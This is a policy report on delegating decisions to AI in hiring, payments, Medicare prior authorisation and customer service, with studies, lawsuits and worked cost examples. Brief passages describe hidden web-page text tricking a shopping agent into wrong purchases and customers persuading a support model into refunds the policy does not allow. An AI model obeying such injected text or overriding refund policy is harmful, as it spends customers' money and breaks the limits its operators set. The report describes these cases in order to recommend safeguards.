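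The delay may explain part of the better retention. Applicants who are still available a week later may have fewer other offers, which would make them more likely to stay.

The savings depend on wages. Jabarian and Henkel's rough estimates put an interview by a recruiter at $2.48 in a low-wage country and $6.37 in a high-wage one, and an interview by AI at $1.30 to $3.03. At the highest AI price, the system would never pay for itself in the Philippines. These estimates do not include the later review. (After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm.)

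When job applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI, and those who did had lower test scores on average. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports that offering the choice helps firms and skilled applicants but puts less experienced applicants at a disadvantage.

### Why consistency may have mattered

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the results to "controlled variance", meaning that the AI adapted its questions to each applicant but kept closer to the interview guide than the recruiters did. *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, a reader's notes on a January 2026 version of the paper, reports that the AI covered 45% of the guide's topics on average, compared with 38% for recruiters. Recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant didn't meet some requirement, while the AI ended 7% of its interviews early for that reason.

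Suppose two applicants are equally good, but the first one's recruiter asks about experience in call centres and the second one's asks mainly about the journey to work. The first applicant will look stronger on paper because of the questions. With 131 recruiters in the experiment, such differences could add a lot of noise to the hiring decisions.

Less noise can also lead to more offers. Fewer than one applicant in ten gets an offer, so a recruiter who learns little about an applicant has good reason to say no. With better information, the recruiter can recognize more of the suitable applicants.

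Among people who applied in person, recruiters gave less weight to interview scores and more to the language test when the AI had conducted the interview. This fits poorly with the explanation that the AI's interviews were more informative, because recruiters should then have relied on them more. The recruiters may have distrusted interviews they had not conducted themselves.

The experiment randomly varied whether the AI or a recruiter conducted the interview, but not how consistent the interview was, so other differences between the two could explain the results. A firm could test whether consistency matters by having some of its recruiters follow the guide more strictly. If it does, those recruiters should get some of the same benefit as the AI.

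### Replacing the résumé with an AI interview

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, tested AI at an earlier stage of hiring. They randomly assigned about 37,000 applicants for a junior software job to either ordinary résumé screening or an AI interview that rated their skills. Recruiters then chose 35 people from each group for a final interview with interviewers who did not know which group each applicant came from. Nineteen from the AI group passed (54%), compared with 12 from the résumé group (34%). With so few finalists, this gap could be due to chance.

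Only 24% of the applicants invited to the AI interview completed it, and the AI route tended to select younger people with less experience. Two of the four researchers also work for the company that supplies the system.

The study also suggests that résumés are unreliable. In a sample of 720 applicants, 21% claimed at least one required skill that the AI interview rated as "not familiar". The AI may have been wrong about some of them, but a system that ranks résumés cannot check such claims by questioning applicants.

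### Language models that rank résumés

Several studies have found that language models treat similar applicants differently. Aka and colleagues cite one from 2025 in which models scored résumés higher for women but lower for Black men with comparable qualifications. In another, models drafting acceptance emails favoured names associated with White men over Hispanic names.

An employer needs to check for bias across combinations of characteristics, such as race and sex. If a model raises Black women's scores by two points and lowers Black men's by two, and equal numbers of each apply, the average for Black applicants stays the same, so checking by race alone would miss the bias. Small gaps also matter when few people pass. If 10% of applicants normally reach the next stage and a bias lowers one group's rate to 8%, that group loses a fifth of its places.

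Recruiters are biased too, so an employer should measure bias in both the recruiters and the software. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had AI and professional recruiters assess the same interviews, and found several cognitive biases in the recruiters' assessments. In Jabarian and Henkel's survey, 6.0% of applicants interviewed by a person reported gender discrimination, compared with 3.3% of those interviewed by AI. To test for bias, an employer could make two versions of each résumé that differ only in the name, then give both to the software and each to a different recruiter.

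Language models also seem to rate their own writing more highly. In 2025, Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer to write their résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. This advantage has nothing to do with the job, and an applicant can gain it by guessing which model the employer uses.

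Applicants can also use a model to tailor every application to the advertisement, so employers learn less from tailoring. In a 2025 study of the website Freelancer.com, Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert found that before language models arrived, employers were willing to pay more for workers who sent customised applications, but afterwards they were not. They estimate that if written applications revealed nothing about ability, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

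An applicant's AI agent may soon deal directly with the employer's. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compared such exchanges with a single judgement by a language model and found that the exchanges changed both how many applicants got through and which ones. The résumés were artificial, so the experiment can't establish which method chose better workers.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) reviewed 40 representative works on AI in recruitment, none of which established that a system can safely make final hiring decisions by itself.

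### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California may help decide who is responsible when a supplier's software screens people out. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday for discrimination in 2023, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Mobley says Workday's software blocked his applications for more than 100 jobs before employers could consider them, as Hale (2026) reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*.

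Workday did not employ any of these applicants, but in 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday may have acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated rejecting applicants to its software. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the group pursuing age claims, which the court provisionally allowed in May 2025. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and not to allow wider group claims about race, sex, age and disability. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

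Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each customer chooses which features to use, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants report the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not.

That comparison would be of little use if most applications fail anyway. Suppose employers without the software interview 4% of applicants and employers with it interview 2%. The software would halve applicants' chances, yet nearly all of them would report being rejected by both kinds of employer. Finding the difference requires records of whom the software scored and what happened to them, which applicants don't have. Even the data that Workday handed over does not include ages.

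If the court holds Workday responsible as an agent, suppliers will have a strong reason to test their software for bias. They can often do this better than their customers, because a firm with 200 applicants has too few to detect a small bias. If Workday succeeds in breaking up the group, applicants will have to sue separately, and few will do so over a job they might not have got anyway.

Employers may be liable whatever the outcome of the case against Workday. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since 1 October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Employers should record every score and rejection, and their contracts should require the supplier to provide the data needed to investigate a complaint.

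### Which screening errors are tolerable

The conditions for error tolerance set out earlier give different answers for the three uses of AI.

| | AI chooses one or two radiologists | AI interviews and a recruiter decides | AI rejects résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a mistake | A cancer may grow for two years | A person may lose one job offer | A person may lose one interview, or many if other employers use the same software |
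| Noticed | Often, once symptoms appear | At once if the call fails, rarely if the questions were poor | Almost never |
| Can be undone | Partly, by later treatment | Yes, with a second interview | Only if somebody rereads rejected résumés |
| Independent | No | No | No |
| Borne by | The patient | The applicant | The applicant |

Errors in mammography are the most serious, but mammography also has the best evidence, and a radiologist reads every image. Wrongly rejecting a résumé does less harm, but nobody finds out about the error, so the employer has no reason to correct it.

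An employer can find some of the suitable applicants its software rejects by interviewing a random sample of everyone it rejects. Suppose the software rejects 2,000 applicants, and the employer interviews 100 of them and finds that 5 deserve an offer. The software has then probably rejected about 100 suitable people, although the true number could be anywhere from about 30 to 230. Having recruiters conduct the 100 interviews would cost $637 at Jabarian and Henkel's highest estimate.

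The Swedish results apply most directly to programmes in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate. The results do not apply to patients who already have symptoms, because cancer is much more common among them, so a low score would be less reassuring.

The interview results come from entry-level jobs with a standard test and a constant supply of vacancies. An employer with one vacancy can't make 12% more offers, and a month's employment reveals little about how well somebody would do in a senior post. Jabarian thinks the current technology best suits high-volume, structured roles, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* The experiment doesn't support letting software reject applicants, because recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

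## Approving payments and medical claims

Software has approved card payments for decades without much public complaint. In January 2026, the US government brought in private companies that use AI to review requests for medical treatment, and people complained within weeks. The software's accuracy explains only part of this difference, which also depends on who notices a wrong refusal, how easily that person can get it reversed, and who profits from it.

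### A card payment, step by step

Suppose a customer buys a $300 coat online.

1. The shop sends details of the purchase to the bank that issued the card. The bank may ask for an extra identity check at this point. If the customer's device or the delivery address is unfamiliar, the customer has to confirm the purchase in the bank's app or type in a code.
2. The shop's own bank then asks for the money through a card network such as Visa. The message includes the card number, the amount, the kind of shop and its country.
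3. The issuing bank checks that the card is valid and the account has enough money. Its software scores the payment by comparing it with the card's recent use, such as the number of purchases in the last hour. The network may add a score based on payments at other banks.
4. The bank compares the score with its threshold, which should reflect what each kind of error costs, and approves or declines the payment.
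5. If the customer later finds a payment that somebody else made, the bank refunds it and may reclaim the money from the shop's bank. This is called a chargeback. The shop can contest it, for example with proof of delivery.

Generally, the shop bears the loss from online fraud if it skipped the identity check, and the issuing bank bears it if the buyer passed the check.

The customer is well placed to notice both kinds of error. They see at once when a payment is wrongly declined, and can often fix it within a minute by confirming the purchase or using another card. If a fraudulent payment is approved, it appears on their statement.

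### Speed, fraud and wrongful declines

No person could decide whether to approve a payment in the time allowed. Visa processed about 258 billion payments in the year to September 2025, or roughly 8,200 a second. If a person took ten seconds to check each one, about 82,000 people would have to be working at all times, and shoppers would have to wait those ten seconds. Visa said in 2019 that its model analysed each payment in about a millisecond.

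Fraud is rare: the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority found that it affected about one card payment in 6,700 (0.015%) in the first half of 2023, and 0.031% of the value of card payments. They also found that card fraud was about ten times as common when the money went outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require an extra identity check. This suggests that the check works, although payments abroad may be riskier for other reasons. Across all kinds of payment, fraud rose from about €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024.

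Wrongful declines are much harder to count, because the bank rarely learns whether a payment it declined was genuine. When Mastercard launched a new scoring system in 2016, it cited an estimate by the research firm Javelin that wrongly declined payments in the United States were worth $118 billion a year, 13 times as much as card fraud. That estimate is old, and Mastercard was selling a system meant to reduce wrongful declines. The estimate also overstates the harm, since many of those customers presumably paid another way.

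The identity check is valuable because fraud is so rare. Suppose again that software flags 90% of frauds and 1% of honest payments, that a fraud costs $100 and that a wrongful decline costs $10. At the European fraud rate, it flags about 10,100 payments in every million, and only 135 of them are fraudulent. Declining them all would leave the bank about $86,000 worse off than approving them all. Suppose an identity check costs 50 cents in annoyance and abandoned purchases, and stops nine frauds in ten. Sending one to each of those customers instead would leave the bank about $7,000 better off than approving them all.

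### When an AI agent does the shopping

Fraud-detection software is trained partly on how people behave. An AI agent that makes a purchase from a server in a data centre at three in the morning, and fills in the form in a fraction of a second, looks much like a criminal's program. The bank therefore needs evidence that the customer authorised the agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has the customer sign a digital mandate stating what the agent may buy. Visa and Mastercard have developed their own ways for shops to recognise approved agents.

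A valid mandate doesn't settle every dispute. If a customer asks for a black coat and the agent buys a navy one, no thief was involved, but the customer still didn't want that coat. Hidden text on a web page could also trick the agent into buying the wrong thing, and the payment would pass the usual checks because the agent does belong to the customer. One fault in a popular agent could cause it to place the same wrong order for thousands of people. Customers can limit the damage by capping what the agent may spend and confirming large purchases themselves, although this is less convenient.

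### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Prior authorisation requires a doctor to get an insurer's approval before giving a treatment. Private insurers use it widely, but traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, has seldom used it. Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements* reports that prior authorisation applied to less than 1% of 2023 spending on Part B, which covers doctors' services and outpatient care. According to the USC Schaeffer Center, requiring approval could reduce wasteful spending and steer patients away from unnecessary treatment, but it could also delay necessary care and add paperwork.

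On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, a private technology company reviews requests for 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, including epidural injections for back pain (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*).

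Doctors may treat the patient without asking for approval first. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), Medicare then withholds payment while the contractor asks for the patient's records and decides whether the treatment met the coverage rules. If it did not, Medicare refuses the claim, even though the doctor has already done the work.

If the doctor does ask first, the contractor should normally decide within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*, by the Washington contractor Virtix Health, explains that AI may approve a request but not refuse one. A clinician has to review every refusal. WISeR is therefore an example of one-sided delegation, like Canada's system for extending visitors' stays.

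The rule does not cover every request that fails. A contractor can dismiss a request for reasons such as an invalid patient number, and CMS states that nobody reviews the medical necessity of dismissed requests. The doctor can send a corrected request, but the patient waits longer.

The rule also protects patients only if clinicians have time to disagree with the software. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 refusals. Cigna disputed this account of its process. In WISeR, two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Spending 20 minutes reviewing each refusal would occupy about 14 clinicians full time, which is feasible for two companies, so the number of refusals doesn't show that the reviews were hasty. CMS could settle the question by publishing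 how long the reviews took.

### What contractors earn from a refusal

Medicare's regular contractors receive the cost of reviewing claims. WISeR's contractors receive a share of the money that Medicare does not spend. For each refusal that qualifies, the guide's method amounts to:

payment = B × (1 − d) × 25% × Q

Here B is the average amount Medicare pays when a patient in that area has the treatment. The discount d is the share of such claims that Medicare was already refusing as medically unnecessary in 2025. Q ranges from 90% to 100%, depending on the contractor's quality score, which reflects accuracy and timeliness.

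If the treatment costs Medicare $1,000 and d is 5%, a contractor with a good quality score earns $237.50 for refusing it and nothing for approving it. The worst quality score reduces the payment to $213.75, so a contractor that fell from the best score to the worst could make up the loss by refusing 11% more requests.

CMS has other ways to discourage wrong refusals. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes regular audits and the power to withhold payments or remove a contractor from the pilot. A contractor gets only one payment per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and pays for every review itself. It gets nothing if the doctor resubmits within 120 days and wins approval. It also loses the payment if the patient or doctor wins an appeal.

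The appeal rule is weaker than it sounds because a patient who is refused approval cannot appeal until a doctor has given the treatment anyway and Medicare has refused the claim. Somebody has to risk paying for the treatment first. If the patient gives up, there is no claim to appeal, and the contractor keeps its money.

A bank has more balanced incentives because it earns a fee when it approves a genuine payment and may have to cover the loss when it approves a fraudulent one. CMS could give its contractors similar incentives by paying them a fixed fee per review and deducting money for both wrong approvals and wrong refusals found in an independent audit of randomly chosen decisions.

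### Fewer treatments, for unknown reasons

The best evidence on WISeR's effects comes from a study by Neprash and Barnett, published in *JAMA* in October 2026 and summarised in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). In the first six months, epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% in the pilot states relative to other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%.

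| Change in use | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other targeted services | −22% | −4% |
| Services planned for the pilot but left out | −2% | +5% |

The last row shows no significant change in the services left out of WISeR. If a weak economy or a shortage of doctors in the pilot states had caused the fall, those services should have fallen too, so WISeR probably did reduce treatment. The effect on Medicare patients may be larger than these figures, because the counts include patients with other insurance.

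But lower use does not show that the refusals were right. A programme that turned away a random fifth of patients would also reduce treatment by 20%. Some doctors may have stopped offering a treatment because of the paperwork, and some patients may have been waiting for an answer. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop* says that the study cannot determine whether patients needed the care they went without.

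The effect also faded between the first quarter and the second. Contractors may have cleared their backlogs, or doctors may have learned what documents to send. In either case, some of the early drop would reflect delay rather than avoided waste.

An independent blind review of randomly chosen requests, as suggested for Utah's prescription renewals, could show whether the refusals were right. CMS audits its contractors, but 31 House Democrats complained in a letter that the agency had not released comprehensive data on the pilot, according to Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

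### Backlogs, missing letters and refusals

Much of what is known about the pilot's first months comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes how CMS has run the pilot. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Innovaccer, in Ohio, had missed two deadlines for opening its website for requests. Virtix Health, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its "denial patterns".

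Other records EFF obtained show that one request went unanswered for 83 days and that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. Ohio doctors described patients in severe pain still waiting for a decision.

In April, the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals. The hospitals reported that patients used to have these procedures within about two weeks, but approval alone now took four to eight. The survey is small, and hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure. Still, CMS confirmed in its own letters that there were serious delays.

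The contractors mostly blamed a rushed start. Genzeon accepted "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said it had joined about a month after the others, and that its problems were technical and did not affect clinical decisions. Virtix reports its average decision time fell from a peak of 8.97 days to 0.51 days by the eleventh week.

Even so, CMS required Virtix to submit a plan for correcting its failure to meet the three-day limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). The failures may date mainly from the early weeks, but the average can also be low when some patients wait a long time. If software approves 95% of requests in a fifth of a day and the other 5% take 6.4 days, more than twice the limit, the average is still only 0.51 days. The slow requests would mostly be those that went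 to a physician.

### How much of this was the AI's fault

| Problem | Likely cause | Would more accurate AI fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| No decision letters in Arizona | Rushed start | No |
| Late website in Ohio | Unfinished software and changing requirements | No |
| Waits for the tracking number needed for payment | Partly Medicare's older claims systems | No |
| More refusals than approvals in Washington | Unclear | Perhaps |

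In Ohio, the AI may have played little part at first. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was not ready and that the company would approve every request automatically until it was. If it did, the early delays there were not caused by the AI misjudging patients.

The refusals in Washington are harder to explain. Virtix attributes most of them to documents that don't yet meet Medicare's requirements. Such a refusal can follow the rules and still delay treatment the patient needs. Other possible causes are strict reviewers, poor advice from the software, or the money a refusal earns. EFF asked for any tests of the software's accuracy and bias, but does not list any among the documents released so far. Without such tests, nobody outside the programme can tell how often the AI is wrong.

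Better software would not remove the financial incentive. A contractor could use a perfectly accurate system to find requests that are safe to approve and still lean towards refusing the doubtful ones.

### The pilot's status

On 12 May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the notice creating WISeR to Congress before the notice took effect. In *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), GAO rejected the health department's argument that the notice was only guidance, because the notice changed the rights and duties of doctors and patients. The finding concerns how CMS introduced the pilot, so it isn't evidence about the quality of the pilot's decisions.

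Congress has not stopped the WISeR pilot. A House committee approved a ban on funding it in June, but the bill containing the ban stalled. In July, the Senate voted along party lines against repeal, as Olsen (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*. In early December 2026, WISeR is still running under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December, and the next spending bill could end the pilot.

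CMS may also expand the pilot. A June 2025 planning document discussed adding more urgent services, such as cancer treatment and air ambulances. A three-day wait for these services would do far more harm than a three-day wait for a routine injection does to most patients.

### MiDAS and Robodebt

Two earlier government systems show how much harm wrong decisions can do when people have to disprove them. Both used fixed rules that people had written, not modern AI.

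From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment benefits. When a claimant's records did not match an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant questions, often through an online account they no longer used. If no answer came within ten days, it could find the person guilty of fraud without human review. The state then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. The state later reviewed about 22,000 fully automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong.

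Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared benefit claims with tax records. The tax records often showed only a yearly income, so the system spread it evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and properly claimed benefits for the next six. The system would assign them $1,000 of income in every fortnight, so they would appear to have claimed benefits while earning. Recipients had to find old payslips to prove otherwise. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts.

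The government treated a rough estimate as proof and left hundreds of thousands of people to correct it. Anyone could have found the error in the estimate by hand, so a more accurate model was not the main thing missing.

### Why few appeals do not prove few errors

An appeal corrects an error only if the person knows about the decision, suspects that it is wrong, has the time and evidence to contest it, and reaches a reviewer who gets it right. The US health department's inspector general reported in 2018 that people appealed only about 1% of refusals by private Medicare plans, and that the plans overturned 75% of the appealed refusals.

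The Hertel Report's *Prior authorization troubles persist as WISeR model faces scrutiny* describes a more recent analysis of limited data from insurers. About 7% of refused claims went to appeal, and two thirds of those appeals succeeded. This means that people appealed about 70 of every 1,000 refusals and won about 47. We can learn almost nothing from these appeals about the other 930, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 5%, if those 930 were all correct, to about 98%, if none were.

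The insurer can't assume that two thirds of the other refusals were also wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some win because they send new documents rather than because the first decision was careless. It also can't assume that people who didn't appeal agreed with the decision. If independent doctors reviewed 100 of the unchallenged refusals and found 20 wrong, the insurer should expect about 186 errors among the 930, four times as many as the appeals had corrected.

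Because there are few appeals, taking back a contractor's payment is also a weak deterrent. If doctors and patients overturn one wrong refusal in ten, the contractor keeps its $237.50 for each of the other nine. To make wrong refusals unprofitable, CMS would have to charge more than $2,100 for each one overturned. The share overturned may be higher in WISeR, because a doctor can resubmit a request as often as necessary without giving the treatment first.

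A successful appeal may not correct the rule that caused the error. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of an Australian tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging a person's income could not prove a debt. The government accepted the result in each case but did not challenge the reasoning in a higher court, where a loss would have bound it in every other case. Robodebt continued for two more years. An organisation that delegates refusals should therefore treat each successful appeal as a possible sign of a fault in the system, and reopen every earlier case that the same fault could have affected without waiting for complaints.

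## Answering customers

A customer who wants a bank or insurer to reverse a wrong refusal has to contact it, and AI now answers many of these calls and messages. Customer service is an obvious task to delegate because many questions are simple and repetitive. Christian Terwiesch, a professor interviewed by Knowledge at Wharton, notes that service also "has to be provided on demand", so staff can't use a quiet morning to get ahead of a busy afternoon.

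### How a system handles a request

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to refund a kettle that stopped working after 35 days. The shop accepts ordinary returns for 30 days but refunds faulty goods for a year.

1. The system searches the shop's policies and the customer's order for relevant passages. It may find the 30-day rule and miss the exception, or find last year's policy.
2. A language model drafts an answer from those passages. Even with the right passages, it can leave out a condition or invent one, such as a promise to pay for postage.
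3. The system takes any action that the answer requires, such as sending $40 to the customer's card. It may pay twice, or tell the customer it has paid when the payment failed. A customer may also talk it into a refund that the policy doesn't allow.
4. If the system can't finish the request, it hands the customer over to an employee. It may do so too late, or lose what the customer has already explained. Wilson (2026), in *Klarna’s AI Customer Service Roadmap*, recommends giving the employee the conversation, the account details, a list of what the system has tried and the likely reason for the handover.

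The shop can guard against bad refunds with ordinary software that the language model can't override. If that software blocks refunds over $50 and second refunds for the same order, a customer can't get round those limits by persuading the model. Misstated policies are harder to block because no simple rule can detect them, so the shop has to find them by testing the system and auditing its answers.

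### What a high resolution rate can hide

Customer service departments use several measures of success.

- The containment rate is the share of contacts that the system finishes without an employee. It is coverage under another name, and some firms call it the resolution rate.
- First-contact resolution is the share of problems solved without the customer having to get in touch again.
- The repeat-contact rate is the share of customers who come back with the same problem within a set time, such as a week.
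- The satisfaction score is the average rating from customers who answer a survey.

Wilson warns that contained conversations can include those of customers who gave up or couldn't reach a person. Suppose 1,000 tenants each contact the housing association about one problem. A call with an employee costs $8 and solves nine problems in ten, and a chatbot conversation costs 50 cents. The association could have employees answer everyone, use a chatbot that readily hands tenants over to employees, or use a chatbot that makes employees hard to reach.

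| | Employees only | Chatbot, easy handover | Chatbot, hard to reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations the chatbot finishes | 0 | 700 | 900 |
| Of these, problems solved | 0 | 400 | 450 |
| Of these, tenants who give up | 0 | 100 | 250 |
| Of these, tenants who call an employee later | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Calls that employees answer | 1,000 | 500 | 300 |
| Problems solved in total | 900 | 850 | 720 |
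| Total cost | $8,000 | $4,500 | $2,900 |
| Cost per problem solved | $8.89 | $5.29 | $4.03 |

A manager could report that the first chatbot solves 70% of problems, although it solves only 40%. Counting all 700 conversations as successes and ignoring the repeat calls would also make the cost per problem look like $2.99 instead of $5.29.

The first chatbot still saves $3,500, but it leaves 50 more tenants with an unsolved problem than the employees did. The saving disappears if those problems cost more than $70 each on average, and a neglected leak could easily cost more than that.

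Cost per problem solved is also a flawed measure, because tenants who give up cost the association nothing. The second chatbot has the lowest cost per problem solved, but it solves the fewest problems. Compared with the first, it saves $1,600 and leaves another 130 tenants without help, which is about $12 saved per abandoned problem. The association therefore needs to consider the number of problems solved as well as the cost. It can estimate that number by phoning 100 randomly chosen tenants one week after the chatbot recorded their problems as resolved.

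### Klarna's claims

The Swedish payments company Klarna has made some of the best-known claims about replacing customer service staff with AI. Klarna (2024) announced that an AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff, matched their customer satisfaction scores, cut repeat inquiries by 25%, and reduced the time customers took to resolve an issue from 11 minutes to under two.

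The figure of 700 agents is hard to interpret. It implies each agent would have handled about 3,300 conversations a month, or one every three minutes of a 160-hour month. That pace is possible with 11-minute errands only if agents handled several chats at once or the 11 minutes included waiting. According to OODA Loop, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in 2025 that the assistant handled 1.3 million errands a month, previously the work of about 800 people, which is only about 1,600 errands per person. Klarna's two figures clearly don't measure the same thing, perhaps because an errand can take more than one conversation.

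In May 2025 Klarna's CEO, Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (The Star, *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, 2025). Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely for a few hours at a time. It had never stopped using human agents, though headlines described the recruiting as a retreat from AI. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna still outsourced work to "a few thousand" agents and hoped to eventually replace them with the new recruits. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that, apart from these recruits, Klarna would still not replace employees who left.

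By November 2025, Klarna was claiming that its assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to the trade publication CX Dive. Customer service and operations nevertheless cost $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. Klarna had 32% more active users, so the cost per user fell about 10%, from 49 cents to 44. The assistant was already running in both quarters, so comparing them can't show how much Klarna saved by introducing it.

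Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers complained that the assistant gave generic answers and couldn't handle complicated questions. Klarna said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with its human agents. Both could be true, because the assistant gets the easier questions. Suppose human agents satisfy 90% of customers with simple questions and 60% of those with difficult ones. If AI takes over all the simple questions and satisfies 75% of those customers, it will outscore the agents, who now get only difficult questions. But if two thirds of questions are simple, overall satisfaction will have fallen from 80% to 70%. Klarna could make a fair comparison by sending a random share of simple questions to human agents.

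Siemiatkowski told Charter in February 2026 that Klarna was rethinking its approach and would use AI for the simplest tasks and to support its human agents. CX Dive later quoted him calling AI "the cheap customer service" that everyone gets and human contact the "VIP experience", but he also wants to offer a person to everyone who asks for one. Klarna will find it hard to do both if many customers ask. He also says Klarna laid nobody off when it introduced the assistant, because the agents worked for outside firms that moved them to other clients, though CX Dive had earlier reported layoffs.

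### Commonwealth Bank and an online retailer

Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a clearer mistake. In July 2025, after introducing an AI system to answer phone calls, it told 45 customer service staff that their jobs were redundant. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union said that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the staff keep them.

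The bank's own figure should have raised doubts about cutting 45 jobs. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 fewer calls a week save about 333 hours, which is the work of fewer than ten full-time staff. The cut would have been justified only if the average call lasted about 47 minutes or something else was also reducing the work. The association's helpline also showed that when staff are already busy, a small error in estimating the number of calls can make waits much longer.

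A large online retailer had better evidence that its system worked. In 2025 Lu Fang and colleagues reported a series of randomised experiments at the retailer. In one, a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought anything raised sales by about 16%. The retailer's other uses of generative AI had smaller effects, some close to zero. The researchers attribute the differences to how much the AI improved on what the retailer already did.

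The retailer could compare its results with those of similar shoppers who didn't get the chatbot, while Commonwealth Bank relied on an estimate of calls avoided. Mistakes also mattered less at the retailer, because a shopper who gets a poor answer about a lamp can buy another lamp, but a bank customer who can't get through may have a blocked card. But higher sales don't prove the answers were accurate, since a chatbot could also sell more by exaggerating.

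Klarna falls between the two. It had many simple questions to automate, such as whether a payment had gone through, and it kept enough staff to be able to change course. But its published averages don't separate the AI's effect from the difficulty of the questions.

### How many firms have cut agents

Most customer service departments have not cut staff because of AI. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the research firm Gartner surveyed 275 service leaders, and 21% said their organisations had made such cuts. Those organisations cut an average of 16.7% of their agents over 18 months. If all the organisations surveyed were about the same size, that would be roughly 3.5% of all their agents. Gartner (2025) asked 321 leaders a similar question in October 2025, and the share was 20%, so it barely changed in a year when the models improved a great deal.

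A department can shrink without laying anyone off if, say, it loses a tenth of its agents each year and replaces none of them. In the newer survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze, and 39% were moving agents to other parts of the business.

A few companies report much deeper cuts. According to CX Dive, Salesforce, which sells AI agents, cut its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000, and its chief executive credited AI. This shows how much a company is willing to cut, but not whether its customers got better or worse service.

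Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that cut service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. In the newer survey, 7% of leaders said they had already rehired after earlier cuts, and 11% planned to within 18 months. If all of the 7% had cut staff because of AI, they would make up a third of the organisations that did so, but some may have made those cuts for other reasons.

### AI that assists agents

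The best evidence on AI in customer service comes from an older system that suggested replies for human agents to use or ignore during chats. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,179 agents who answered questions for a large software company. The company gave agents the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who were still waiting.

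Agents resolved 14% more problems an hour with the assistant. The least experienced and least skilled resolved 34% more. The most experienced gained little, and the quality of the best agents' conversations may have declined. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Customers also treated agents better and asked for a supervisor less often, and fewer new agents left.

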